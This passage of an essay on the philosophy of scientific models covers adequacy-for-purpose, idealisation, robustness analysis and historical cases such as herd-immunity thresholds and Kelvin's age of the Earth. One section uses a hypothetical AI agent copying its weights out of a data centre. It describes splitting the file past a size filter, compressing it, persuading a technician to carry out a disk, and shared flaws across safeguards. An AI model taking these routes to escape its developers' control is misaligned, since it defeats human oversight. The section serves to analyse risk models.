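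Parker illustrates reliability with a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is nearby. Its developers want it to predict whether the surge at particular places on the US coast will exceed set danger levels during a 48-hour forecast period. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it, following a particular method in ordinary circumstances, without power cuts and in a climate like today's. The model is adequate in this context if their predictions are very likely to be correct. It might still be inadequate for a planner deciding where to build houses meant to last a century.

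When an event is rare, the definition can count a model as adequate even though it never predicts the event. If only one hurricane in fifty pushes the water above the danger level at a town, a model that always predicts safety will be right 98 per cent of the time but useless for deciding when to evacuate. Stating the purpose more carefully avoids this. The purpose could require correct warnings when the water does rise. It could also, as Parker points out, restrict how the user achieves it, for instance by requiring the model to predict an event for roughly the right reasons.

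Testing an argument restricts the choice of model in the same way. The model with a moving, point-sized Moon is adequate for predicting that Alice's rocket will miss at ordinary speeds, but not for testing Bob's argument, because the rocket's speed makes no difference in that model.

### More than a match with the target

Parker holds that a model must jointly suit its target, user, method, background circumstances and goal. A delicate physical model for teaching may stop working because the room vibrates. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complex for its users to find the explanation in it. A forecasting model may contain an idealisation that amplifies the errors forecasters commonly make when they estimate the starting conditions. The same model might do well with a better way of estimating those conditions, so whether an idealisation is acceptable depends on the method used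 with the model.

On Parker's account, even an excellent model can be inadequate for a particular use because its user is confused or the method is poor. This may seem to blame the model unfairly, but Parker replies that the model is inadequate only in those uses, and that scientists often need to know whether they will succeed with the methods they actually have. The best remedy may be to improve the method rather than the model.

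Another worry is that this makes convenience as important as accuracy. Parker agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but a model that is too slow or too opaque can stop today's scientists from reaching their goal just as an inaccurate one can. A convenient model that gives wrong answers is still inadequate, because it also keeps its users from reaching their goal.

### Gathering evidence of adequacy

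Sometimes the way a model is built is enough to show that it is inadequate for a purpose. A climate model with a slab ocean does not represent any dynamics inside the ocean, so it cannot give insight into how those dynamics will change as greenhouse gases rise. We can see this without running the model, and we can check the necessary conditions for testing an argument in the same way. Construction can also count in a model's favour, though usually less decisively. If mice share certain biochemical pathways with humans and are easy to house in a laboratory, researchers have some reason to expect that mice will show whether a drug works in people.

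Assessors can also test a model's components separately. Engineers sometimes set a requirement for each component in advance, such as keeping a variable within 5 per cent of its observed value. But a model can still be adequate when one component has large errors, because another part may reliably compensate or the errors can be corrected afterwards, as forecasters routinely do with the known biases of weather models. Components that each pass their own tests can also fail together if they interact in a way those tests don't cover.

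One direct way to test a model is to try it on a sample of the uses it is meant for. Suppose forecasters use the storm-surge model for 59 storms and predict correctly every time. If their true success rate were 95 per cent or lower, the chance of getting all 59 right would be less than 5 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that their true rate is above 95 per cent, provided that the 59 storms are a random sample of the storms they will face. If all 59 were weak, the record is little evidence of how well they would predict a strong one.

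An indirect test tries the model somewhere else, and the assessor then judges how much of the result carries over.

### When the event must never happen

Nobody wants to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether a model correctly predicts how radioactive material would spread. Years without a breach also provide little evidence about which model correctly estimates the risk of one. If one model puts the risk at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent, the chance of ten years without a breach is about 90 per cent under the first and 99 per cent under the second. That outcome is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate.

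The remaining evidence comes from the model's construction, its components and indirect tests. For the reactor, assessors can check how well the model simulates the spread of other materials in other places. Parker warns that success in these tests may give only weak support if the terrain there is simple and the terrain around the reactor is more complex.

In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, the philosopher Joel Katzav gives a reason why such tests can be hard to interpret even with plenty of data. He argues that scientists can't tell what a climate model's success in one respect implies about its accuracy in another unless they know how the two are connected, and that their main tool for quantitative questions of this sort is the climate models themselves. His example is the meridional overturning circulation, a system of Atlantic currents. Around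 2010, leading models could simulate its collapse in the twenty-first century only with an inflow of fresh water about ten times the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how much this flaw affected the models' predictions, and their success with twentieth-century global temperatures was irrelevant to that question.

Models of AI catastrophe are harder to evaluate than climate models because there is no comparably long record of the system they describe. When the evidence cannot show that a model is adequate for the purpose that matters most, Parker suggests looking for a related purpose that is easier to achieve and still worthwhile.

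### One AI question and five purposes

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent in its data centre. The agent consists essentially of a file of 1,000 gigabytes, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run a copy. Could the agent get a copy of itself out? Copying was one of the routes past a restriction in the extinction argument, and people might want a model of it for at least five purposes. (The figures are made up, so they show how the models differ and nothing about real data centres.)

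| Purpose | Question |
|---|---|
| Prove a possibility | Could a copy get out at all? |
| Refute a claim of impossibility | Does the filter on outgoing files make it impossible? |
| Bound the risk | What is the shortest time in which a copy could get out? |
| Estimate the risk | How likely is a copy to get out this year? |
| Rank policies | Which of two safeguards would prevent more copies? |

**Proving that a copy can get out** takes only one sequence of events in which one does. The model can leave out how often that sequence occurs, but it must include how each step comes about. If the model is a computer game in which agents can teleport, a copy will get out, but only because the rules allow it.

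Katzav's idea of a real possibility helps explain what is missing. In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023), he counts a state of affairs as a real possibility if nobody knows that it is not the case and it is compatible with "the basic way things are" in its domain. Circumstances and laws or mechanisms similar to the actual ones must be able to bring it about. Teleporting fails this test. A staged network with roughly the connections and permissions of the real one might pass, even without staff, as long as real staff could fail to notice in time.

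Katzav proposed in 2014 that scientists assess climate models by asking whether their results are real possibilities, instead of whether the models are adequate for a purpose, because it is often unclear whether a climate model can predict long-term changes within a stated margin of error. Parker replies that he has only swapped one purpose for an easier one, since a model can be adequate for revealing real possibilities. If scientists are unsure even about that, she regards this as an unfortunate limit on what they know, not a flaw in the adequacy view. She seems right, but her reply doesn't undermine his practical advice to ask the easier question.

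Even showing that something is possible can be difficult. The philosopher Gregor Betz holds that something is possible only if it is logically consistent with everything we know. An idealised model includes assumptions we know to be false, so its output alone cannot establish this. Katzav requires only consistency with knowledge that at least approximately represents the basic way things are. One of his cases is Antarctica, where warming may remove floating ice shelves and expose tall ice cliffs, which could collapse and expose further cliffs. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard used an ice-sheet model to support the possibility that Antarctica will add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100, partly through this mechanism. The simulation alone cannot establish that possibility by Betz's standard. Whether it can by Katzav's depends largely on whether the simulated cliffs collapse for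 roughly the reasons that real ones would.

A model meant to refute a claim of impossibility should take its assumptions from that claim. Suppose a developer says that no copy of its AI agent can get out because a filter blocks every outgoing transfer larger than one gigabyte. The agent could split a 1,000-gigabyte file into pieces of one gigabyte each, which the filter would allow through. This model leaves out the staff, the network and almost everything about the agent, but it is enough to refute the developer's reasoning. A model in which somebody had switched off the filter would not refute it, however realistic the model was, because the developer's claim assumes that the filter is on.

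Engineers can test this directly here too, by sending out a harmless file of random numbers, of the same size and in the same pieces, and seeing whether the filter stops it. This test doesn't risk letting a copy of the agent get loose, which must never happen.

The developer now limits all outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, so the agent needs at least 1,000 / 10 = 100 days to send out a 1,000-gigabyte copy. This calculation assumes that the agent uses the whole allowance, loses no data and goes unnoticed. These assumptions may all be false, but they all favour the agent, so correcting them could only lengthen the time.

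Leaving out something that would help the agent is much more serious. If the agent can compress the file to a quarter of its size, the minimum falls to 25 days, and if it can persuade a technician to carry out a disk, the limit on traffic no longer guarantees any minimum. A model for this purpose can leave out obstacles, but it must include every route and every shortcut, whereas a possibility proof needs only one route. Parker uses "fitness" for adequacy that comes in degrees. Bounds are an example, since a model that supports a guarantee of 50 days is fitter than one that supports 25, provided that both guarantees hold.

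A model used to estimate the risk needs realistic numbers, because an error in either direction matters. If the agent makes 200 attempts a year and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. With 20 attempts it is about 2 per cent. The estimate also depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the safeguards share a flaw that lets every attempt through, and that without the flaw every attempt fails. Each attempt still has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, but the risk for a year of 200 attempts is 0.1 per cent instead of about 18 per cent.

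Katzav thinks scientists should typically assess whether the predictions of the most complex climate models are possible, rather than attach probabilities to them. *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* (2022) adds the question of how remote a possibility the output represents. Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, asks whether possibilities can replace probabilities. As Katzav recounts the objection, an idealised model can still be reliable, so a critic needs a special reason to distrust it in each case. He answers that he objects to the lack of a reliable way to tell what a model's successes and failures imply for its predictions, not to idealisation as such.

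That complaint applies to the copying example if nobody knows the success rate. But a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to distinguish a success rate of 18 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, and both count as "possible". Ranking possibilities by remoteness would help, though it wouldn't show how much a given reduction in risk is worth.

Estimates also depend on data that somebody else may have prepared. Philosophers use the term "data model" for data that people have selected, corrected and organised for use. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) argues that people should judge data, like other models, by their adequacy for particular purposes. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) objects that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when different people generate and use them. It uses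 an example from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data on communities of microbes, and proposes separating three meanings of "data model".

The copying example shows how such a separation could cause trouble. Suppose an engineer keeps a log of blocked transfers to repair the filter, and merges repeated attempts into one entry because they all point to the same fault. The log works for the engineer, but the 200 attempts become 20 entries, and a risk analyst who takes each entry for one attempt will estimate the yearly risk at 2 per cent instead of 18. The engineer did not have the analyst's purpose in mind, and the analyst may have no way to learn about the merging.

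Bokulich and Parker discuss data that people reuse for new purposes, so their view allows for a fresh assessment at each use. But the analyst can't make that assessment without knowing what the engineer did. The log is inadequate for her purpose whether or not she can tell, which suggests that Wallis's challenge damages adequacy as a working test more than it damages the definition.

Ranking policies can require less information than estimating the risk under each one. Suppose a better filter would halve each escape attempt's chance of success, while retraining the agent would cut the number of attempts by a fifth. The expected number of escaped copies would fall to 50 per cent of its present level with the filter and 80 per cent with retraining. The filter is better whatever the present level is, so we can rank the two policies without estimating that level.

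But a model used to rank policies also has to include how people respond to each one, which an estimate of today's risk can leave out. The better filter may slow the staff's work, so that they exempt some machines. If a share *e* of the attempts goes through exempt machines, the expected number of copies falls only to 0.5 + 0.5*e* of its present level. Once *e* exceeds 60 per cent, retraining is the better policy. Varying *e* to see whether the ranking changes is a small robustness analysis.

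Parker's main real-world example is a ranking model of this sort, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands through the end of this century. It is coarse, but it had to run fast enough to explore many policies within a five-year programme, and they praised it for being transparent and adaptable enough to use with stakeholders. They couldn't test it directly, since at most one of the climate scenarios will come true. Instead they checked, among other things, whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds where serious damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts and stakeholders found plausible.

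The answers were favourable, and Haasnoot and colleagues concluded that the model was adequate. Parker points out that they did not explain why these answers together were enough. The check on the dikes is closest to the model's purpose, because a ranking depends on how the target responds to a change in policy. It is also one of the weaker checks, because experts' judgments of what is plausible may come partly from other models with the same omissions.

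## How to tell a harmless simplification from one that changes the answer

Every adequate model contains false assumptions, and most of them are harmless. To find the harmful ones, it helps to ask why the modeller included each one and how removing it would change the verdict on the argument.

### Why modellers leave things out

Modellers sometimes make a simplifying assumption they know is false because they could not get an answer without it, intending to correct it once better mathematics or data allow. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described this practice in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). The name refers to Galileo, who ignored air resistance to study how bodies fall.

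Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, for example, has an electron circling a nucleus that never moves. The real nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron and wobbles slightly. If the nucleus were fixed, certain light from ionised helium would have exactly 4 times the frequency of the matching light from hydrogen. The astronomer Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr then let the nuclei move and calculated a ratio of 4.00163. McMullin thought that when corrections of this kind improve a model's predictions, we have some reason to believe that the model resembles the thing it represents.

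Bohr's model of the atom also contains a structural error, which is an error in the processes or relations a model represents. It shows electrons travelling round the nucleus on definite paths, which they don't do. Adjusting the paths couldn't fix this, so physicists had to replace the model with quantum mechanics. Bohr could have listed the motionless nucleus as a simplification, but nobody in 1913 could have listed the orbits as a mistake. Checking a model's stated assumptions is therefore not enough to find its structural errors.

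Modellers intend other omissions to be permanent. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) separates McMullin's kind from "minimalist" idealisation, in which the modeller keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon because further detail would hide them. (The third kind uses several incompatible models of one target when no single model serves every aim.) For example, in the 1920s the mathematician Vito Volterra wrote a model of fish in the Adriatic that included little besides prey that breed and predators that eat them. He wanted to explain why predators had made up a larger share of the catch during the First World War, when people fished less, and adding the weather or the age of the fish would not have helped him do that.

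A permanent omission needs a better defence than a temporary one, since nobody plans to correct it. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarises a defence from the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, which is that the model distorts only features that make no difference, so replacing the falsehoods with the truth would barely change its predictions. This test is clear, but people can't always carry it out. *Deidealization* argues that making a model more realistic is rarely a matter of putting back what somebody removed. Some distortions are also so built into a model that nobody can correct them and keep the rest of it.

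### Friedman, Solow and the crucial assumption

One way to avoid the problem is to judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions, as the economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay. His example was the hypothesis that leaves grow as if each were deliberately seeking the most sunlight. Leaves don't calculate anything, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will be denser on the sunny side of a tree.

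Taken literally, the rule that a model should be judged only by its predictions leads to absurd results. In *Camaleones* (2014), better known in English as *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer imagines a model that predicts American inflation from the average height of the previous year's Oscar-winning actors. If we may assume anything, we can build a huge number of such models, and some will keep predicting well by luck. Suppose 1,000 worthless rules each have a 50% chance of correctly predicting whether inflation will rise or fall in a given year. After five years, about 31 will have a perfect record.

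Friedman's essay also contains a more careful view, that a theory should come with a statement of where it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Mäki, in *Rereading and rewriting F53 as a realist statement*, finds the essay so ambiguous and inconsistent that readers can assemble several different positions from it. The literal version is of little use for AI catastrophe, because we need the model before we can see whether its prediction comes true.

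Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), agrees with Friedman that all theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true, but he argues that "crucial" assumptions, those on which the conclusions depend sensitively, need to be reasonably realistic. If a striking result comes from a dubious crucial assumption, the result is suspect too.

Solow was criticising the growth model associated with Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which each unit of output takes a fixed amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and a fixed amount of labour. Suppose it takes 4 units of capital to produce 1 unit of output a year, and people save and invest 12 per cent of output. Capital then grows by 12 / 4 = 3 per cent a year. If the labour force also grows by 3 per cent, there is work for everyone, but Solow described this balance as a knife-edge. If saving slips to 8 per cent, capital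 grows by only 2 per cent. A worker without a machine produces nothing in this model, so jobs also grow by only 2 per cent, and after 50 years about 39 per cent of workers have no job.

Solow then allowed firms to use more labour and less capital, and kept the model's other assumptions. In a standard version, where capital earns a third of all income, the fall in saving no longer causes unemployment. Output eventually grows at 3 per cent again, though output per worker ends up about 18 per cent lower than it would have been. The knife-edge came from assuming fixed proportions. Solow (1994) recalls that Nicholas Kaldor and others removed it by letting the saving rate adjust instead.

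Solow's basic equation assumes full employment, with wages adjusting to ensure it, so it can't be used to estimate how much unemployment there would be while real wages adjusted. The historians Halsmayer and Hoover (2013) dispute his reading of Harrod. They think Harrod was concerned with the instability of economies over shorter periods. If they are right, the assumption Solow replaced in Harrod's model was crucial to a different question from the one Harrod was asking.

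Solow points out in a footnote that an assumption can be crucial for one question and trivial for another. Transport costs were a negligible complication in David Ricardo's theory of trade between countries, but they were vital for Johann von Thünen, who studied how farmers use the land around a town.

### "Only a model"

People can also protect a dubious assumption by changing what they claim for the model. Pfleiderer distinguishes "bookshelf" models, which show only that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions, from models that people apply to the world. He doesn't object to bookshelf models, but before anyone applies one, they should check whether its assumptions are reasonable given what we already know, and whether it omits anything we have good reason to think important. He calls a model a "chameleon" when its supporters draw practical conclusions from it but describe it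 as just a theoretical exercise when someone questions its assumptions.

People can come to treat a model's result as a claim about the world without anyone being dishonest. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) gives an example that it treats as the essence of the essay. An author called Q publishes a model with the result X. Others write that "Q shows that X", meaning that X follows from Q's assumptions. After a while people treat X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic objects to the assumptions, X's defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X is an empirical matter that deserves to be taken seriously until somebody refutes it.

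Pfleiderer's main example is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*. High leverage means a bank finances itself mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. Their model excludes taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and in its main version the bank's assets carry no risk. It follows that the bank should finance itself entirely with deposits. DeAngelo and Stulz state these exclusions, but *The Economist* still cited the paper in a 2013 article on whether regulators should make banks hold more capital. Pfleiderer compares the paper to an imaginary one proving that people should drink alcohol all day, in a model that leaves out liver disease and drunk driving.

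Pfleiderer's second example is more useful because the mechanism is not obviously absent. It shows that a mechanism may exist in the real system and still be far too weak to produce the model's conclusion. Some economists argue that short-term debt disciplines bank managers. In a model by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, a manager can threaten to stop using his special skills unless investors pay him more, but the threat would make depositors rush to withdraw their money, so he doesn't make it. Pfleiderer asks how large this effect would be at a real bank. In 2012 JP Morgan lost 6.2 billion dollars on bad trades, and its depositors did not run. Presumably its chief executive could have demanded the same sum without causing a run, so something other than the model's mechanism stops him from doing so.

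Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, argue that economists should test such models rigorously against data instead of filtering them out beforehand. This seems right where good tests exist, since a filter based on prior beliefs can also exclude a surprising truth. But Pfleiderer argues that good tests are much rarer than people suppose. When people told him that the debt-discipline theory was still an open empirical question, he asked what test would settle it, and most had nothing to propose. Tests of AI catastrophe are rarer still, so filtering is hard to avoid, but people also disagree more about the background knowledge it relies on. For example, someone who thinks an AI system will always be easy to switch off will filter out different models from someone who doesn't.

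A filter also shouldn't demand more realism than the task requires. The economist Paul Krugman put the right question as "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" in a comment reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary in *カメレオン* (2014). For instance, a model with odd assumptions can refute a universal claim. But *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out that we may not care much about a counterexample that arises only when people behave completely unlike real people.

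### When several false models agree

The obvious way to find out whether an assumption is crucial is to change it and see whether the verdict changes. The ecologist Richard Levins made this into a general strategy, known as robustness analysis, in a 1966 paper on model building in population biology. He argued that no model of a complicated living system can be as general, as realistic and as precise as we would like, so biologists should build several models of the same problem with different simplifications and look for results they share. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If all the models lead to the same result, it probably does not come from the details of any one of them.

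Volterra's fish show how it works. Let *r* be the growth rate of the prey when no predators are around, *m* the death rate of predators without prey, *a* the rate at which predators catch prey, and *b* the number of new predators per prey eaten. The populations balance when

*prey = m / (ab)* and *predators = r / a*.

Fishing kills both prey and predators, which lowers *r* and raises *m*. If each changes by 20 per cent, the prey balance at a level 20 per cent higher and the predators at a level 20 per cent lower. Less fishing has the opposite effect, as in the wartime catches.

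The model unrealistically lets prey multiply forever when there are no predators. If we add crowding that caps the prey at four times their pre-fishing equilibrium, the same amount of fishing raises the prey by 20 per cent and lowers the predators by a third. These numbers differ from the original model's, but the changes are in the same direction, so their direction does not depend on unlimited growth.

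Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's strategy in 1993. They argued that if we know one of the models is true, then anything they all imply is true. But if we know they are all false, it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence of anything, since it might just reflect something the models have in common. If we don't know whether one of them is true, we can't rule this out.

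Levins answered that the models have a plausible common core and differ only in their doubtful parts. If the doubtful parts cover all the admissible possibilities, the result follows from the core alone. This is logically sound, but nobody can normally show that a handful of variants meets that condition. Weisberg's reply, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), gives agreement between models a smaller role. The modeller looks for the structure that produces the shared result and concludes that if predators and prey affect each other in this way, then, other things being equal, killing both favours the prey. The modeller still needs evidence about real fish to establish whether they have that structure.

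In *Buyer Beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected that the variants usually share further idealisations that no one has varied, often because the mathematics would become unmanageable without them. Both versions of the fish model assume that predators live on this prey alone, and a tenth version with the same assumption would not test it. They concluded that robustness analysis helps people discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended it on narrower grounds. They claim only that agreement between variants guards against crediting the main causes with a result that really comes from an assumption made for convenience, not that it can replace data.

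Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. Suppose a model returns a certain verdict 90 per cent of the time if the verdict is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. If one such model returns the verdict, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in its favour. If three models that err independently all return it, the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1. But if a single shared assumption decides what all three return, the second and third add nothing, and the ratio stays at 3 to 1. So when many models of AI risk agree, it helps to check what they all leave out.

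### How many people must be immune to stop an epidemic

The COVID-19 pandemic provides an example in which a simple model left out something real, and the people who added it were also misled.

Epidemiologists write *R0* for the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, one case infects *R0* × (1 − *p*) people on average. New infections start to decline once this number falls below 1, so the herd-immunity threshold is

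*1 − 1/R0*.

With *R0* = 2.5, a common estimate for early 2020, the threshold is 60 per cent.

This model assumes that everybody is equally easy to infect. In fact people differ, and those who catch the disease most easily tend to catch it first, which leaves a population that is harder to infect. Suppose that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Let *CV*, the coefficient of variation, be the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. When a share *S* of people remains uninfected, their average susceptibility has fallen to *S* to the power *CV*² of its original level. One case then infects

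*R0 × S × S^(CV²) = R0 × S^(1+CV²)*

people. Setting this equal to 1 gives a threshold of

*1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1+CV²))*.

With a *CV* of 1, the threshold falls from 60 to about 37 per cent. At that point 63 per cent of people are still uninfected, they are on average 63 per cent as susceptible as the population was at the start, and 2.5 × 0.63 × 0.63 is about 1.

| CV | Threshold at R0 = 2.5 | Total infected if nothing slows the epidemic |
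|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 80% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% |

(The last column is higher because people who are already infected when the threshold is reached go on infecting others for a while.)

Several groups added variation in 2020. Tom Britton, Frank Ball and Pieter Trapman included differences in age and social activity, which lowered the threshold in their model from 60 to 43 per cent. In a preprint that May, Gabriela Gomes and colleagues suggested that the *CV* was probably between 2 and 4, so the threshold might be only 10 to 20 per cent. They reached a similar range in a later preprint by fitting models to the epidemics in four European countries.

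Nobody could measure the *CV* well, and it is hard to infer from the course of an epidemic. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population has caught the disease, and that each case now infects 1 person instead of 2.5. If everyone is equally susceptible, immunity has lowered the number only to 2.25, and lockdowns and caution account for the rest. But a *CV* of 2.8 would explain the whole fall without any change in behaviour. Both explanations fit the figures so far, but they imply opposite outcomes when people go back to normal life. A modeller who underestimates the effect of caution will overestimate the *CV*.

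Evidence from the Brazilian city of Manaus counted against the very low thresholds. Lewis Buss and colleagues found detectable antibodies in 44 per cent of blood donors there in June 2020, after a large first wave. With a *CV* of 2 and an *R0* of 2.5, even an unchecked epidemic should have stopped after infecting 29 per cent of people. Blood donors may not represent the city, but correcting for people whose antibodies had faded, or who never had detectable ones, raised the estimate to 66 per cent.

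Manaus then had a devastating second wave in early 2021. This is weaker evidence against the low thresholds than it looks, because a new variant of the virus had appeared and some people's immunity had probably waned. The formulas with and without variation both assume that the virus doesn't change and that immunity lasts. As Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's argument implies, the formulas' agreement on these assumptions was no evidence that the assumptions were true.

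Alexei Tkachenko and colleagues suggested in 2021 that part of the variation in people's social activity was temporary. People who go to many gatherings one month may stay at home the next. An outbreak can subside when it runs out of sociable people, but it will spread again as others become more sociable, so the population is protected only temporarily. The models that predicted a low herd immunity threshold correctly included differences between people, but they assumed that these differences were permanent and large, even though their size was poorly known.

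### Checking an omission

The first test of a suspected omission is to add the missing factor to the model and vary it across its whole plausible range. If the conclusion stays the same, the omission is harmless for that purpose. If it changes, one can calculate the value at which it does. Suppose a city in 2020 wanted to know whether immunity in 20 per cent of its people was enough to stop the epidemic. The formula shows that 20 per cent is enough only if the *CV* is at least 1.8. The city could then ask whether the evidence supported a figure that high, which is easier to discuss than whether the model was "realistic". A single threshold calculated from one guess at the *CV* doesn't show this dependence, even if it comes from a more detailed model.

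Even when nobody knows the range, it may still be possible to work out the direction of the error. Variation in susceptibility can only lower the threshold for immunity acquired through infection, so a planner who ignored it would err on the side of caution, as long as the other assumptions held. But different omissions can cause errors in opposite directions. If a new variant raises *R0* to 6, the threshold with a *CV* of 1 is 59 per cent, almost the same as the simple model gave for the original virus.

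The direction of the error can also depend on the question. Suppose a developer uses two safeguards to stop an AI agent from copying itself out of a data centre, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail 1 per cent of the time, but if one flaw defeats both, both fail 10 per cent of the time. Ignoring the shared flaw makes the system look safer than it is, but in the earlier example of 200 escape attempts against the same defences, ignoring a shared flaw made at least one escape look much more likely than it was.

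When two models still disagree, their supporters should say when each applies, which is fairly easy for the epidemic models. If health workers vaccinate people at random with a perfect vaccine, the most susceptible are no more likely than others to become immune, so the threshold is 1 − 1/*R0* however much people vary, as Gomes's group said. If immunity comes from infection and the differences between people last, the lower formula applies. If the differences come and go, the epidemic only pauses at the lower figure. A health ministry planning a vaccination campaign can therefore use the 60 per cent figure without settling the dispute about variation, but a ministry hoping that infections will end the epidemic needs to settle it first.

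## Risk assessments that an omitted process overturned

Epidemiologists could revise their COVID-19 models within months because new data kept arriving. Other mistaken models have lasted for decades, or until the harm was done. People usually explain such failures by pointing to one process that the model left out. These explanations also need checking, because in two of the best-known cases people have pointed to the wrong process.

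### The age of the Earth

In 1862 William Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, asked how long ago the Earth's crust had become solid. Thomson was a physicist, who later became Lord Kelvin. Rock gets hotter with depth, which means that heat is flowing out of the planet. Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid ball that began at one temperature throughout and has since lost heat only by conduction, the passage of heat through material that does not itself move. Let *V* be the difference between the original temperature and that of the surface, *κ* the rate at which heat diffuses through rock, and *g* the rise in temperature per foot of depth. After a time *t*,

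*g = V / √(πκt)*, so that *t = V² / (πκg²)*.

Kelvin took *V* as 7,000 °F, *κ* as 400 square feet a year and *g* as 1 °F for every 50 feet, which gives 98 million years. He admitted that nobody knew much about how rock behaves at high temperatures, so he allowed "very wide limits" and concluded that the crust was probably between 20 and 400 million years old.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The geologists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter report in American Scientist (2007) that Kelvin's calculation gives only 24 to 96 million years, even with today's best values. His wide limits allowed for errors in the values he used, but not for an error in his assumption about how heat leaves the Earth.

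Conduction is so slow that after 98 million years it has cooled only about the outermost 100 kilometres of the Earth. As this cool layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so in Kelvin's model a much older Earth would have a much gentler gradient than miners had found. In 1894 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, saw that this holds only if the interior doesn't move. If hot material circulates inside the Earth (convection), it keeps bringing heat to the bottom of a thin solid lid, and the gradient in the lid stays steep. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, Perry's model allows any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

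A rough version with Kelvin's own figures shows where the extra time comes from. The gradient across a 50-kilometre lid starts at about 78 °C per kilometre. Suppose that everything below is perfectly mixed and cools together. The gradient then shrinks in proportion to *e^(−t/τ)*, where

*τ = (lid thickness × Earth's radius) / 3κ ≈ 2.9 billion years*,

and it takes about 2.2 billion years to fall to the 36 °C per kilometre that Kelvin used. The heat now comes from the whole planet instead of its outermost 100 kilometres.

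Kelvin's main error was to assume that heat could leave the Earth's interior only by conduction, and Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees. Many people instead blame his ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, a view Ernest Rutherford encouraged in a 1904 lecture. But adding radioactivity to Kelvin's model barely changes the answer. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat that now leaves the planet, but it is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In Kelvin's model, only the heat from the top 100 kilometres or so, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume, could have reached the surface.

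The previous section tested an omission by adding the missing factor and checking whether the verdict changed. The case of radioactivity suggests that the result can depend on what else is in the model. Radioactive heat from deep in the mantle makes little difference in a model of a rigid Earth, where it cannot escape, but more in a model where the mantle convects. Someone who tested each omission separately could wrongly dismiss one that matters only in combination with another.

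Perry noticed the crucial omission and pointed it out in *Nature* in 1895, after failing to persuade Kelvin in private. Kelvin had reason to resist, since he knew from the tides that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle are as rigid as steel. Perry answered that a material can be rigid over a day and still flow over a billion years, and noted that passages in mines slowly close up. He also alluded to one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets sank through a layer of shoemaker's wax over several months while corks rose through it.

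Kelvin's published reply, which survives in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, addressed a different suggestion of Perry's, that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. Perry had used an increase of 75 per cent for every 100 °C. Kelvin cited experiments that found practically no change in basalt and marble, and a decrease in rock salt, anhydrite and quartz. He was right about this, but he had refuted only one of the ways heat might travel faster at depth. He then lowered his estimate of the Earth's age to about 24 million years.

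Kelvin had a second line of evidence that seemed to confirm the first. He had calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years if its energy came from gravity. The Sun's energy comes from nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about then. The two estimates agreed because both were much too low, for different reasons.

Geologists still apply Kelvin's equation to the ocean floor, which cools as it moves away from the volcanic ridges where it forms. The equation accounts for the depth of most of the seabed.

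### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers had expected five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it produced 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands.

The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons make tritium from it too.

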